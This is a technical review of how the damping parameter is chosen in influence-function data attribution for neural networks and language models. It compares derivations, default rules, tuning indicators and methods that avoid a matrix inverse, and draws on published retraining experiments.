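| Curvature σ | Undamped, 1/σ | From training, (1 − e^(−10σ))/σ | Damped, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

As with LiSSA, the curves differ most at intermediate values of σ. Matching them at σ = 0 is a natural choice, but matching them where half of the undamped weight remains would give λ = 0.69/(ηK). The derivation therefore determines λ up to a modest factor, a much tighter constraint than the PBRF provides.

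It also changes how to interpret a ranking that depends on λ. In the worked example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1. After 500 steps, ηK is 50, and the training formula gives A a score of 1.00 and B a score of 0.69. After 2,000 steps, ηK is 200, and A's score is still 1.00, but B's is 2.01. Each order is correct for its own run, because a short run doesn't move far along the flat direction. On this view, someone who picks λ without considering the length of training may get scores that describe a run of a different length from the one that produced the model.

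The formula assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant during the K steps and that different steps are statistically independent. Both quantities change a lot over a whole training run, so SOURCE divides the run into segments and estimates them for each segment from saved checkpoints. Each later segment multiplies the effect of earlier ones by e^(−ηKσ), using its own η, K and σ. Later training therefore erases earlier effects in sharp directions but keeps them in flat ones, which no single damped inverse can reproduce. An ordinary damped influence score roughly corresponds to SOURCE with one segment.

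The damping also depends on the optimizer. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's gradient. If an optimizer multiplies every gradient by a fixed matrix P, the same calculation gives a damping matrix of P⁻¹/(ηK) instead of λI. The damping then differs between parameters, and using Adam's nominal learning rate as η in 1/(ηK) can make it wrong by a large factor.

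SOURCE itself doesn't need λ. EK-FAC supplies the eigenvalues explicitly, so the code can apply the exponential formula to each one. This formula also avoids the damped inverse's blow-up at σ = −λ. With ηK = 10 and σ = −0.1, the formula gives a weight of 17.2, while the damped inverse with λ = 0.1 doesn't exist. However, the formula's weights grow exponentially as σ becomes more negative, reaching about 22,000 at σ = −1. Bae and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton matrix partly to avoid this kind of instability.

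### A tenth of the mean eigenvalue

The best-known rule for language models uses the curvature and ignores the length of training. It goes back to Grosse and colleagues, who computed a separate damping value for each layer in their EK-FAC experiments:

**λ_layer = 0.1 × (mean eigenvalue of that layer)**

The paper states this rule in one sentence of its experimental setup and doesn't derive it there. Setting λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue caps every weight at 1/λ, or 10 divided by the mean eigenvalue, so even the flattest direction gets at most ten times the undamped weight of a direction with average curvature. In the worked example, the rule gives the λ of 0.05 that ranked A first.

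Tying λ to the eigenvalues makes the ranking independent of the scale of the loss. If someone divides every loss by 512, perhaps by averaging over the 512 tokens of a sequence instead of summing, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues fall by a factor of 512. A fixed λ would then be 512 times larger relative to the curvature. Under the rule, λ shrinks by the same factor as the eigenvalues, so the order of the examples stays the same.

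Setting λ separately for each layer similarly protects against differences between layers. Suppose a programmer stores one layer's weights at a tenth of their old size and has the layer multiply them by 10 before use. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the layer's gradients are 10 times larger, and its eigenvalues and the products q_j t_j are 100 times larger. Under the rule, λ_layer also grows by a factor of 100, so the layer's contribution to the score doesn't change. With one λ for the whole network, this rescaling would change the scores.

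Layers can differ greatly in curvature. Take two layers of equal size with mean eigenvalues of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶. A single λ equal to a tenth of the overall mean would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the second layer's mean. Most of the second layer's directions would then have nearly equal weights, as in the plain inner product. The layerwise rule gives that layer a λ of 10⁻⁷, so its curvature still affects the weights. However, those weights can then reach 10⁷, which amplifies the errors if the layer's small eigenvalues are poorly estimated.

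Layerwise damping fits the PBRF well, since the objective can have a separate movement penalty for each layer. It fits the SOURCE formula less well because, under plain SGD with one learning rate, 1/(ηK) is the same for every layer.

Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC scores matched the PBRF better than plain inner products did. For the language model, the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the inner product had no noticeable relationship to it. These results suggest that the rule keeps λ small enough for the curvature to affect the scores. They don't show that 0.1 is better than other multiples of the mean eigenvalue, because the PBRF has its own λ and the published comparison is with the inner product, not with those multiples.

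A shared damping rule becomes more attractive as models grow. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of four attribution libraries on methods that include EK-FAC, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. At that size, nobody can choose λ by retraining. A shared rule would also make it easier to compare compression studies that use EK-FAC scores as their reference, such as the one by Heo and colleagues.

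### Evidence from diffusion models

The most direct evidence that a default can work comes from diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) adapted K-FAC and EK-FAC to these models in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. They claim better LDS than earlier methods without method-specific tuning. Their default λ was a constant 10⁻⁸, added for numerical stability, so they tested a different fixed rule from a tenth of the mean eigenvalue.

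The main experiments used a network with 38.3 million parameters and two training sets, 50,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and a 5,000-image subset showing cars and horses. Five models were trained on each of 100 random halves of each set. The experiments measured how well the scores predicted changes in the loss on 200 generated images, using the default damping value and a range of others.

EK-FAC generally worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small λ. TRAK, the main competitor, compresses gradients by random projection and uses the empirical Fisher matrix. It often failed completely when λ was too small, and it did noticeably worse when λ wasn't tuned to the problem. EK-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting, even when TRAK used its best damping value from the sweep.

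Part of the reason is probably the rank of the curvature matrix. The study projected gradients to 32,768 coordinates for TRAK, but an empirical Fisher matrix built from 5,000 examples has a rank of at most 5,000, so at least 27,768 of its eigenvalues are zero. In exact arithmetic, the corresponding directions contribute nothing to the score. In practice, they contain rounding errors, and dividing by TRAK's default λ of 10⁻⁹ multiplies those errors by a billion. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that their version of K-FAC avoids the low-rank problem. The result therefore supports a simple default for a well-behaved curvature estimate, but gives no reason to expect the same default to work for other estimates.

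The study also shows why people want a default. Each CIFAR benchmark required retraining 500 models for half the original number of steps, or 250 times the original number in total. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that tuning λ this way would be infeasible in most applications. Reusing a published value also requires care, because the public TRAK code adds damping to a curvature matrix summed over the training examples, while their code uses the average. To have the same effect, λ must therefore be 50,000 times larger in the TRAK code for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 times larger for the subset.

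LDS tests only the order of the predictions, which was more accurate than their size. With λ = 10⁻⁸, influence functions overestimated how much the loss would change when half the data was removed. They also predicted decreases about as often as increases, although the loss nearly always rose. More damping would shrink the predictions, but the study suggests other possible causes of the errors, including the curvature approximation and the stability of diffusion models when their training data changes. A default that ranks subsets well may still be a poor choice for someone who needs to estimate the size of an effect.

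### The missing derivation of 0.1

The main objection to the popular rule, which sets λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, is that neither theory leads to the constant 0.1. The PBRF is defined for any positive λ. SOURCE gives λ = 1/(ηK), which halves when training lasts twice as long, while the popular rule's value changes only if the curvature does. The two values agree only when ηK equals 10 divided by the mean eigenvalue, which is long enough for a direction of average curvature to converge almost completely.

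For a language model, the rule can correspond to a very long training run. Klochkov and Liu estimated the mean eigenvalue for OPT at about 9 × 10⁻⁶. If we treat the whole model as one layer, the rule sets λ to 9 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to an ηK of 1.1 million, or 11 million steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. This doesn't refute the rule, because Adam's rescaling could make the effective steps much larger than the nominal learning rate suggests. But Klochkov and Liu used λ = 5 for the same model, more than five million times as much, so anyone who says that theory supports "standard" damping has to explain which of these values it supports.

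The best reply is that 0.1 is a convention, and theory supports the form of the rule better than the specific value. Both derivations add a positive amount to the eigenvalues, and λ must have the same units as the curvature. A multiple of the mean eigenvalue meets both requirements, and the exact multiple may not matter much. In the worked example, any multiple above about 0.023 ranks A first, so 0.1 and 0.03 give the same order, but 0.02 does not.

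Fixing the multiple in advance also keeps researchers from trying ten values of λ and picking the one whose top documents look most relevant to the query, which is tempting when they have no retrained models to check against. Relevance to the query is not the same as influence on the model. This is a good reason to choose a rule before looking at the results, but a much weaker reason to believe the resulting ranking if the top documents change when the multiple moves from 0.1 to 0.03.

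## The case for tuning damping in each setting

Instead of following a fixed rule, one can choose λ separately for each model and dataset by checking the scores against retraining, or against a measure that predicts the retraining result with less compute. The argument for this is mostly empirical. The useful range of λ can differ by many orders of magnitude between settings, and a poor choice can eliminate most of the scores' agreement with retraining.

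### Early evidence from regularized training

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models and removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. The predicted and actual effects of removing them had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, which generally rose with λ.

However, their λ was a penalty on the size of the weights during training, and they retrained the model for each value. Such a penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, so the score formula looks the same as with damping, but the penalty also changes the actual effects of removing data. A heavily penalized model changes less when training data is removed, and a linear approximation is most accurate for small changes. Damping added only at the inversion step changes the predictions but not the actual effects, so it can also widen the gap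 between them. The result therefore only weakly supports using large damping on a trained model.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran similar tests on neural networks. The smallest, whose Hessian they could compute exactly, classified iris flowers. When they trained it with a weight penalty, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining. Without the penalty the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51. Damping at that value did not make up for the missing penalty, though they report no other values.

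The penalty didn't always help. For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation for a ResNet-18 on MNIST was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.11 without. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.69 without. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so the figures are noisy. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* later re-examined how these experiments validated the scores. Still, the results gave an early reason to doubt that one setting would suit every network.

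### A sweep across methods and models

Wang, Deng and colleagues studied damping and the other settings that users have to choose. They tested ordinary influence functions with three ways of computing the inverse: conjugate gradient, LiSSA and explicit inversion, which was feasible only for the last layer. They also tested TRAK; LoGra, which compresses gradients layer by layer; and TracIn, which has no λ because it replaces the inverse curvature with the identity matrix and sums gradient products over several checkpoints.

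The tests used three pairs of datasets and models, which were MNIST with a multilayer perceptron, a two-class version of CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-2 with a ResNet-9, and Wikipedia text with GPT-2. Each sweep varied one or two settings, kept the rest at their defaults, and computed LDS from 50 retrained models. The default values of λ, taken from the original papers, are 0 for TRAK, 10⁻⁵ for explicit inversion, 10⁻³ for LiSSA and LoGra, and 10⁻² for conjugate gradient.

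Most methods were sensitive to at least some settings. The clearest result for damping is the tripling of LDS mentioned earlier, which came from raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² with conjugate gradient. Part of this gain may come from the solver, which by default stopped after ten steps whether or not it had converged. Larger damping makes the equation easier to solve in ten steps. Someone who uses the same solver benefits either way, but the result doesn't show that an exact inverse would also need a λ of 10⁻².

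Wang and colleagues also found that the best settings did not transfer between models. For example, scores from the checkpoint at the fifth training epoch were the best on MNIST but poor on CIFAR-2. They leave open why later checkpoints sometimes gave worse scores than earlier ones.

### Why more dimensions made TRAK worse

The sweep also helped explain an odd result from *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced the TRAK method. As the method's random projection kept more coordinates, LDS rose at first but fell beyond a certain point. Keeping more coordinates preserves inner products more accurately, so LDS should have kept rising. *TRAK* hypothesized that projecting to fewer dimensions has a regularizing effect, which competes with the loss of accuracy.

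The two-direction example from earlier shows how this can happen. The eigenvalues were 1 and 0.001, the query gradient was (1, 0.1), and the training gradients were (1, 0) for A and (0.2, 0.1) for B. Without damping, A scores 1.00 and B scores 10.20. If we compress each gradient to a single number by adding its two coordinates, the query becomes 1.1, A becomes 1, B becomes 0.3, and the curvature matrix becomes 1.001. The undamped scores are then 1.10 for A and 0.33 for B. If we subtract the second coordinate instead, they are 0.90 and 0.09.

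A ranks first either way, as it does with enough damping. After compression, the flat and sharp directions share a denominator, so nothing is divided by 0.001. Keeping both coordinates gives the flat direction its own denominator again, and B's score returns to 10.20.

A random projection of a real network does something similar on a larger scale. When the projection keeps few coordinates, each one mixes many directions, which hides the small eigenvalues. As the number of coordinates grows, small eigenvalues reappear in the projected matrix, and TRAK's default λ of 0 does not limit their weight.

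If this explanation is right, damping should remove the problem, and Wang and colleagues found that it does. With 8,192 coordinates, TRAK did badly when λ was low, but once they tuned λ, the larger projection gave the better LDS. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they report that LDS improves monotonically with dimension when λ is tuned along with it. They conclude that LDS had fallen because of insufficient tuning. The explanation also fits the finding in *TRAK* that LDS peaked at a higher dimension when the scores combined more models, since combining models should average out some of the noise that flat directions amplify.

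Heavy compression is a poor substitute for damping because it also discards information needed to rank examples correctly. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that TRAK correctly identified the most positively influential example 68% of the time with 1,350 coordinates, 44% with 900 and 26% with 450.

### How many dimensions a projection needs

Hu and colleagues give the theory behind this interaction, proving that a random projection to m coordinates preserves the undamped scores only if m is at least the rank r of the curvature matrix. With fewer coordinates, the projection sends some nonzero gradient in the matrix's range to zero. That gradient's score with itself drops from a positive value to zero, so no percentage limit on the error can hold for every gradient.

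With damping, the effective dimension d(λ) takes the place of r. The theorem covers projections whose rows are independent random vectors of a standard kind, such as Gaussian ones. If m is at least a constant times

**(d(λ) + log(1/δ)) / ε²**

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the projected score of every pair of gradients in the range is within ε √(I₀(q,q) · I₀(t,t)) of the exact damped score. This is the error limit described earlier, where I₀ is the undamped score.

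The proof compares the damped curvature matrix before and after projection. If projection doubled the apparent curvature of a direction with σ_j = λ/100, the undamped weight would fall by half, but the damped denominator would change by only 1%. Projection can therefore badly distort flat directions without much effect on the damped score. Hu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on d(λ)/ε² is the best possible in the worst case for Gaussian projections, since some curvature matrices require that many coordinates.

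LoGra's kind of projection is more demanding because it compresses a layer's activations and output gradients separately, and each part has to meet its own accuracy condition. The total number of coordinates then grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the allowed error ε takes 16 times as many instead of four times as many. The theory does not yet cover EK-FAC, because many of the proof's techniques do not work with the eigenvalue correction.

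The assumption that both gradients lie in the range of the curvature matrix holds for training gradients when the matrix is the empirical Fisher. It can fail for a new query. The part of the query gradient outside the range is perpendicular to every training gradient, so it has no effect on the exact score. But random projection does not keep perpendicular vectors exactly perpendicular, so some of this part leaks into the projected score. Hu and colleagues bound this leakage by

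**ε ‖t‖ ‖q_⊥‖ (1/λ + 2σ_max/λ²)**

where t is the training gradient, q_⊥ is the outside part of the query gradient and σ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

This bound considerably weakens the main result, because proving the bound again requires m to be on the order of the rank r. For queries outside the range, which may include most of the ones people care about, the theory does not guarantee the saving expected from damping. The bound is also very loose. With Klochkov and Liu's estimates for OPT, a largest eigenvalue of 780 and a λ of 5, the bracket is about 63, but no weight in the exact damped score can exceed 0.2.

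Hu and colleagues tested logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, each with 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples. The 95th percentile of the error began to fall once m was about as large as d(λ), and the effect of leakage shrank quickly as m grew. They needed an m of 10 to 100 times d(λ) to get close to the best attainable LDS. Because the rank is at most 5,000, a factor of 100 saves coordinates only if d(λ) is below 50. The practical saving therefore depends a lot on where a model falls between 10 and 100.

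More damping makes the projected score match the exact damped score more closely, but the highest LDS usually came at an intermediate λ, so tuning λ to minimize projection error would probably give too large a value. Hu and colleagues instead suggest using a large projection to pick the λ that performs best on a validation set, and only then choosing m. If performance is measured by LDS, picking λ still requires retrained models.

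### An indicator that needs no retraining

Wang and colleagues looked for a quantity they could compute from the trained model alone that would show roughly where LDS peaks. LDS is hard to analyze because it uses ranks, which change in jumps, and depends on which subsets the evaluator drew. They replaced it with the Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, which varies smoothly with λ, and asked when this correlation increases with λ.

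The answer involves three sums, for k = 1, 2 and 3:

**t_k = Σ_j q_j² σ_j / (σ_j + λ)^k**

Here q_j is the component of the query gradient along direction j, and the σ_j are eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix. The indicator combines the three sums:

**ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)**

The theorem states that the correlation rises with λ whenever ξ is below a second quantity, ω, which measures how well the training examples' real effects line up with their gradients' agreement with the query. Finding the real effects requires retraining, so ω is unavailable in practice, but computing ξ requires only the query gradient and the curvature matrix. Both ξ and ω lie between 0 and 1, provided the scores point in the right direction overall.

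ξ measures how evenly the formula weights the directions that matter for this query. It equals the average of the weights 1/(σ_j + λ) divided by their root mean square, with each direction counted in proportion to q_j²σ_j/(σ_j + λ). ξ is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when a few flat directions have far larger weights than the rest, because the root mean square is then much larger than the average.

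For the query (1, 0.1) with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, the values are:

| λ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 11.00 | 10,001 | 0.11 |
| 0.0135 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 4.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

To choose λ, Wang and colleagues compute ξ for a set of test queries at several candidate values and take the value whose average ξ is closest to 0.5. In this example, that gives a λ of about 0.0135. A then scores 0.99 and B scores 0.89, so A ranks first, but the order flips at a λ of about 0.012, which is only slightly lower.

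They also prove that the correlation rises as λ increases slightly from zero, so a little damping gives a higher correlation than none. The proof assumes, among other things, that the query gradient's component in each direction is about as large as is typical for training gradients, and that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is very small. They acknowledge that their assumptions do not always strictly hold.

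### Six tests of the indicator

Wang and colleagues tested the rule in six settings, with both TRAK and influence functions based on the empirical Fisher matrix. The ranges of λ marked on the plots in their slides show how much the settings differ:

| Dataset and model | Coordinates kept | Range of λ on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 512 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ |
| MNIST, logistic regression | all | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵ |
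| MNIST, multilayer perceptron | 512 | 10⁻² to 1 |
| MNIST, multilayer perceptron | 4,096 | 10⁻⁵ to 1 |
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 4,096 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ |
| MAESTRO piano music, Music Transformer | 4,096 | 10⁻³ to 1 |

The λ that the rule selected generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and in many cases it was close to the best value in the sweep. The LDS curve also kept a similar shape whether the retrained models used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data.

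The table is strong evidence against copying a damping value from another paper. The range for logistic regression with 512 coordinates ends at 10⁻⁶, while the range for the multilayer perceptron with the same projection starts at 10⁻². Checking a few values around a default may not reveal that the default is unsuitable. For example, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied its EK-FAC damping from 0.005 to 0.1 around a default of 0.01, on two-layer networks. That check is sensible for one kind of model, but a twentyfold range covers only a small part of most ranges in the table.

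As a baseline, Wang and colleagues set λ equal to an eigenvalue at a fixed quantile of the spectrum, trying the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles. No single quantile did well in all settings. One likely reason is that quantiles count every direction equally, regardless of the query, whereas ξ gives little weight to directions where the query gradient is close to zero.

Tuning λ improved scores that were nearly useless in some settings, but it did not make them accurate. In the plots from the slides, LDS stays below 0.3 in all six settings, even with a well-chosen λ.

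### Weak points of the indicator

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for more damping to help, which is that ξ is below ω. When ξ is above ω, more damping may help or hurt, so even someone who knew ω exactly could stop increasing λ before reaching its best value.

In practice nobody knows ω, and the threshold of 0.5 comes from experiment. Wang and colleagues argue that its exact value matters little because ξ rises steeply around 0.5, and they found that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In the two-direction example, those thresholds give λ values of about 0.011 and 0.0165, but at 0.011, B ranks first. So a threshold can be good enough for LDS, which adds up scores over large groups, without settling the order of two particular documents.

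The rule also relies on ξ rising steadily with λ, which the formula does not guarantee. For the query (1, 1) in the same model, ξ is 0.71 without damping, falls to about 0.30 as λ increases, and then rises again. It passes 0.5 twice, near λ = 0.002 and λ = 0.057, and the rule does not specify which value to use. This query is unusual because its component in the flat direction is far larger than a typical training gradient's. The average ξ rose with λ in all six of the published settings, so the problem may be rare, but a user who computed ξ at only two or three values of λ could miss it.

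A bigger gap is the size of the models tested. GPT-2 appears in the sensitivity study but not in the six tests of the indicator, where the only sequence model generates piano music. The analysis also uses the empirical Fisher matrix, while most work on large language models uses EK-FAC. The formula for ξ would be easy to apply with EK-FAC, which supplies the eigenvalues, but it is unknown whether 0.5 would still be a good threshold.

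Wang and colleagues did not test the convention of setting λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. The wide ranges in the table do not count against it, because a multiple of the mean scales with the curvature. The failure of quantiles does not count against it either, because the mean can be far from any of them. If one eigenvalue is 1 and nine are 0.001, the convention gives a λ of about 0.01, which is ten times the median eigenvalue and a hundredth of the largest.

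In the two-direction example, the convention gives a damping of 0.05 and the indicator gives 0.0135. A ranks first under both, but B's score is more than twice as high with the indicator's value. It is still an open question which rule does better on real networks. Testing this in these six settings would take fairly little compute, because Wang and colleagues took some of their retrained models from a public library called dattri.

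## The case for a better curvature estimate, or for none

Some researchers treat sensitivity to damping as a symptom of a poor curvature estimate, whereas fixed rules and tuning take the estimate as given and only choose λ. If the small eigenvalues are wrong, λ controls how much that error affects the scores, so these researchers argue for improving the estimate or using methods that need no inverse. If they are right, a better curvature matrix should give scores that agree more closely with retraining and change less when λ changes. Researchers have tested agreement with retraining much more than sensitivity to λ.

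### Correcting EK-FAC with an iterative solver

EK-FAC and LiSSA have opposite weaknesses. EK-FAC is fast, but extra compute can't make it more accurate. LiSSA approaches the exact damped inverse, but slowly. In some public comparisons it did worse than the plain inner product, according to Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, whose method, ASTRA, combines the two. It runs LiSSA's iteration but multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's damped inverse:

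**x ← x + α(P + λI)⁻¹[v − (G + λI)x]**

Here v is the query gradient, G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which ASTRA estimates from small batches, and P is EK-FAC's approximation to G. Using an approximate inverse to speed up a solver is called preconditioning. Starting from x = 0 with α = 1, the first step gives EK-FAC's answer, (P + λI)⁻¹v, and later steps correct it. The iteration settles only when (G + λI)x = v, so errors in P affect how quickly ASTRA converges but not its final answer.

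In the two-direction example without damping, suppose EK-FAC estimates the flat eigenvalue as 0.002 instead of 0.001. B's score after the first step is 5.2, when it should be 10.2. Each further step halves the error, so the score is within 1% of the right value after 7 steps, compared with about 9,200 for LiSSA. Real runs need a smaller step size α because small batches add noise. In the four settings where Wang, Nguyen and colleagues plotted convergence, α = 0.01 worked for ASTRA every time, usually in fewer than 200 steps. The best α for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1.

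They compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on two small regression datasets, three image datasets and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Both methods used the same λ in each setting, the value implied by SOURCE, so the difference in LDS reflects how accurately each method applies the inverse. ASTRA did better in almost every setting and often reached an LDS of about 0.5. Averaging the scores from models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6.

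The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, against about 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, including that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated, so ASTRA had more error to correct. Most language models have no convolutional layers, so a gain this large is less likely for them.

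This is good evidence that a better curvature estimate improves scores at a fixed λ. But ASTRA still solves an equation that contains λ, so even a perfect solver would return the scores for a badly chosen λ if given one. The comparison used one λ per setting, so it doesn't show whether ASTRA's scores are less sensitive to damping than EK-FAC's.

### What the flat directions contribute

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also asked which directions produced the improvement. They used multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and set λ to 10⁻⁴ so that flat directions would visibly affect the scores. They computed scores using only the directions whose EK-FAC eigenvalue was above 10⁻¹, then repeated this with cutoffs of 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

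Keeping only the sharp directions made LDS much lower. The sharp directions also converged early in the solve, and LDS kept rising as the flatter ones converged. So the flat directions carry information about what retraining would do, and damping suppresses some of it.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang, Deng and colleagues that raising λ can greatly improve LDS. The two results are compatible if a flat direction helps only when the method estimates its curvature well. Dividing by a badly estimated small eigenvalue amplifies the error along with the signal, and more damping then does less harm than the amplified error. This is the most plausible form of the symptom view, though neither group tested it directly.

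The experiment also removed directions completely, which damping never does. Even a very large λ gives flat directions as much weight as sharp ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against discarding flat directions, as methods that keep only the largest eigenvalues do, than against using a large λ.

### Which approximations cost the most

EK-FAC approximates the Hessian in several steps. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each step degrades attribution. It compared, from least to most approximate, the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of that matrix that ignores links between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, which lacks the eigenvalue correction. The experiments used multilayer perceptrons on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, which were small enough to compute even the full Hessian. Each setting required about 5,000 retraining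 runs.

The comparison used no damping, because adding the same λ to every matrix would have biased the results. It inverted only eigenvalues with an absolute value above 10⁻⁴ and gave all other directions a weight of zero. The size of the weight therefore jumps from zero to nearly 10,000 as an eigenvalue's absolute value rises past the cutoff.

To measure a matrix's error, they applied its inverse to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and checked how far this was from the original gradient. Better matrices generally had lower error and higher LDS, in the order listed above. The table shows how much of the total error and of the total drop in LDS came from each step, for a network with eight layers of 16 units:

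| Step | Share of error at 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss at 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC added the most error at 10 and 100 epochs. Hong and colleagues trace this mainly to K-FAC's eigenvalues, since the two methods share eigenvectors. Anyone using EK-FAC avoids this error. At 1,000 epochs, the step from layer blocks to EK-FAC added more error.

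No single step dominated the drop in LDS throughout training. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the drop in LDS, so matrix error is a poor guide to which approximation to fix first. The part of the Hessian that this replacement discards shrinks as the network fits its training data, and the replacement's share of the drop fell to 5% by 1,000 epochs.

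The early result also complicates the usual advice to prefer the Gauss-Newton matrix, since the true Hessian did well even though it can have negative eigenvalues. One likely reason is that the cutoff removes eigenvalues near zero, whether positive or negative, and no λ is added that a negative eigenvalue could cancel.

Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff, which they list as a limitation. A cutoff of 10⁻⁴ may remove many more directions from one matrix than from another, so some of the differences in the table could come from the cutoff rather than the approximations. The study supports using better curvature estimates, but if a hard threshold replaces damping, the user must still choose a constant.

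### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix by looking at many slightly different models. They sample parameters θ around the trained parameters θ̂ with probability proportional to

**exp(−Σ_i ℓ_i(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)**

This distribution favors models that have a low training loss and are close to the original. The influence of example i on an output f is the negative covariance between f and the loss ℓ_i on example i across the sampled models. If the models that do better on example i also tend to do better on a test example, example i was helping. The formula comes from giving ℓ_i slightly more weight in the exponent and calculating how the average of f changes.

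The γ term, which Kreer and colleagues call localization, looks like the penalty on movement that justified damping earlier. To see whether it acts the same way, suppose that the loss near θ̂ is quadratic, with average Hessian H over n examples. The samples then follow a normal distribution with covariance (nH + γI)⁻¹. If ℓ_i and f are roughly linear over the same region, their covariance is

**∇fᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ_i = (1/n) ∇fᵀ(H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹∇ℓ_i**

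Apart from the constant 1/n, this is the ordinary damped score with λ = γ/n. With 50,000 training examples, a γ of 500 corresponds to a λ of 0.01. Kreer and colleagues agree that localization works the same way as damping, and they show that the damped influence function is the first-order term of their score. The higher-order terms can capture features of the loss that a quadratic approximation misses, but γ still limits how far the samples spread along flat directions.

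Two other settings affect this spread. The first is an inverse temperature β that multiplies the training loss. It changes the equivalent damping to γ/(nβ), so halving β doubles the damping. The second is the sampler's step size ε. At each step, the sampler moves down the gradient of a small batch, pulls the parameters back toward θ̂ and adds random noise with variance ε. If it starts at θ̂, the noise can produce a variance of at most about εT after T steps, however flat the direction is. A short run therefore has an implicit damping effect, much like stopping LiSSA early.

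In retraining tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence functions roughly matched EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and plain gradient similarity. The Bayesian method was slightly ahead on smaller datasets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

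For the largest Pythia models they tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on a small set of queries and training sequences. They had no retrained models at that size, so this result covers only speed, not accuracy. LDS was stable across a wide range of settings in their ablations, but they say there is still no rigorous way to choose γ and β. The method avoids the choice of λ but requires choosing γ, β and ε.

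### Differentiating through training

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each example a weight in the training loss and calculates the exact derivative of the final output with respect to that weight, through every training step. This avoids inverting a curvature matrix, so there is no damping term λ to set.

For plain SGD with learning rate η, let Δ_t be the derivative of the final output f with respect to the parameters at step t. The calculation starts at the last step, where Δ_T = ∇f, and works backward:

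**Δ_t = (I − ηH_t)Δ_{t+1}**

H_t is the Hessian of the batch loss at step t. Each time example i appears in a batch, it adds −ηΔ_{t+1}ᵀ∇ℓ_i to the derivative, where ∇ℓ_i is the example's gradient at that step. The score is the sum of these terms. SOURCE approximates the same process segment by segment, while MAGIC uses the curvature at every step.

Saving every intermediate state would take too much memory, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100, and EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC repeats nearly all of this work for every query, while the total compute for the other two stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows.

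When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a Gemma-2B language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The scores became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes.

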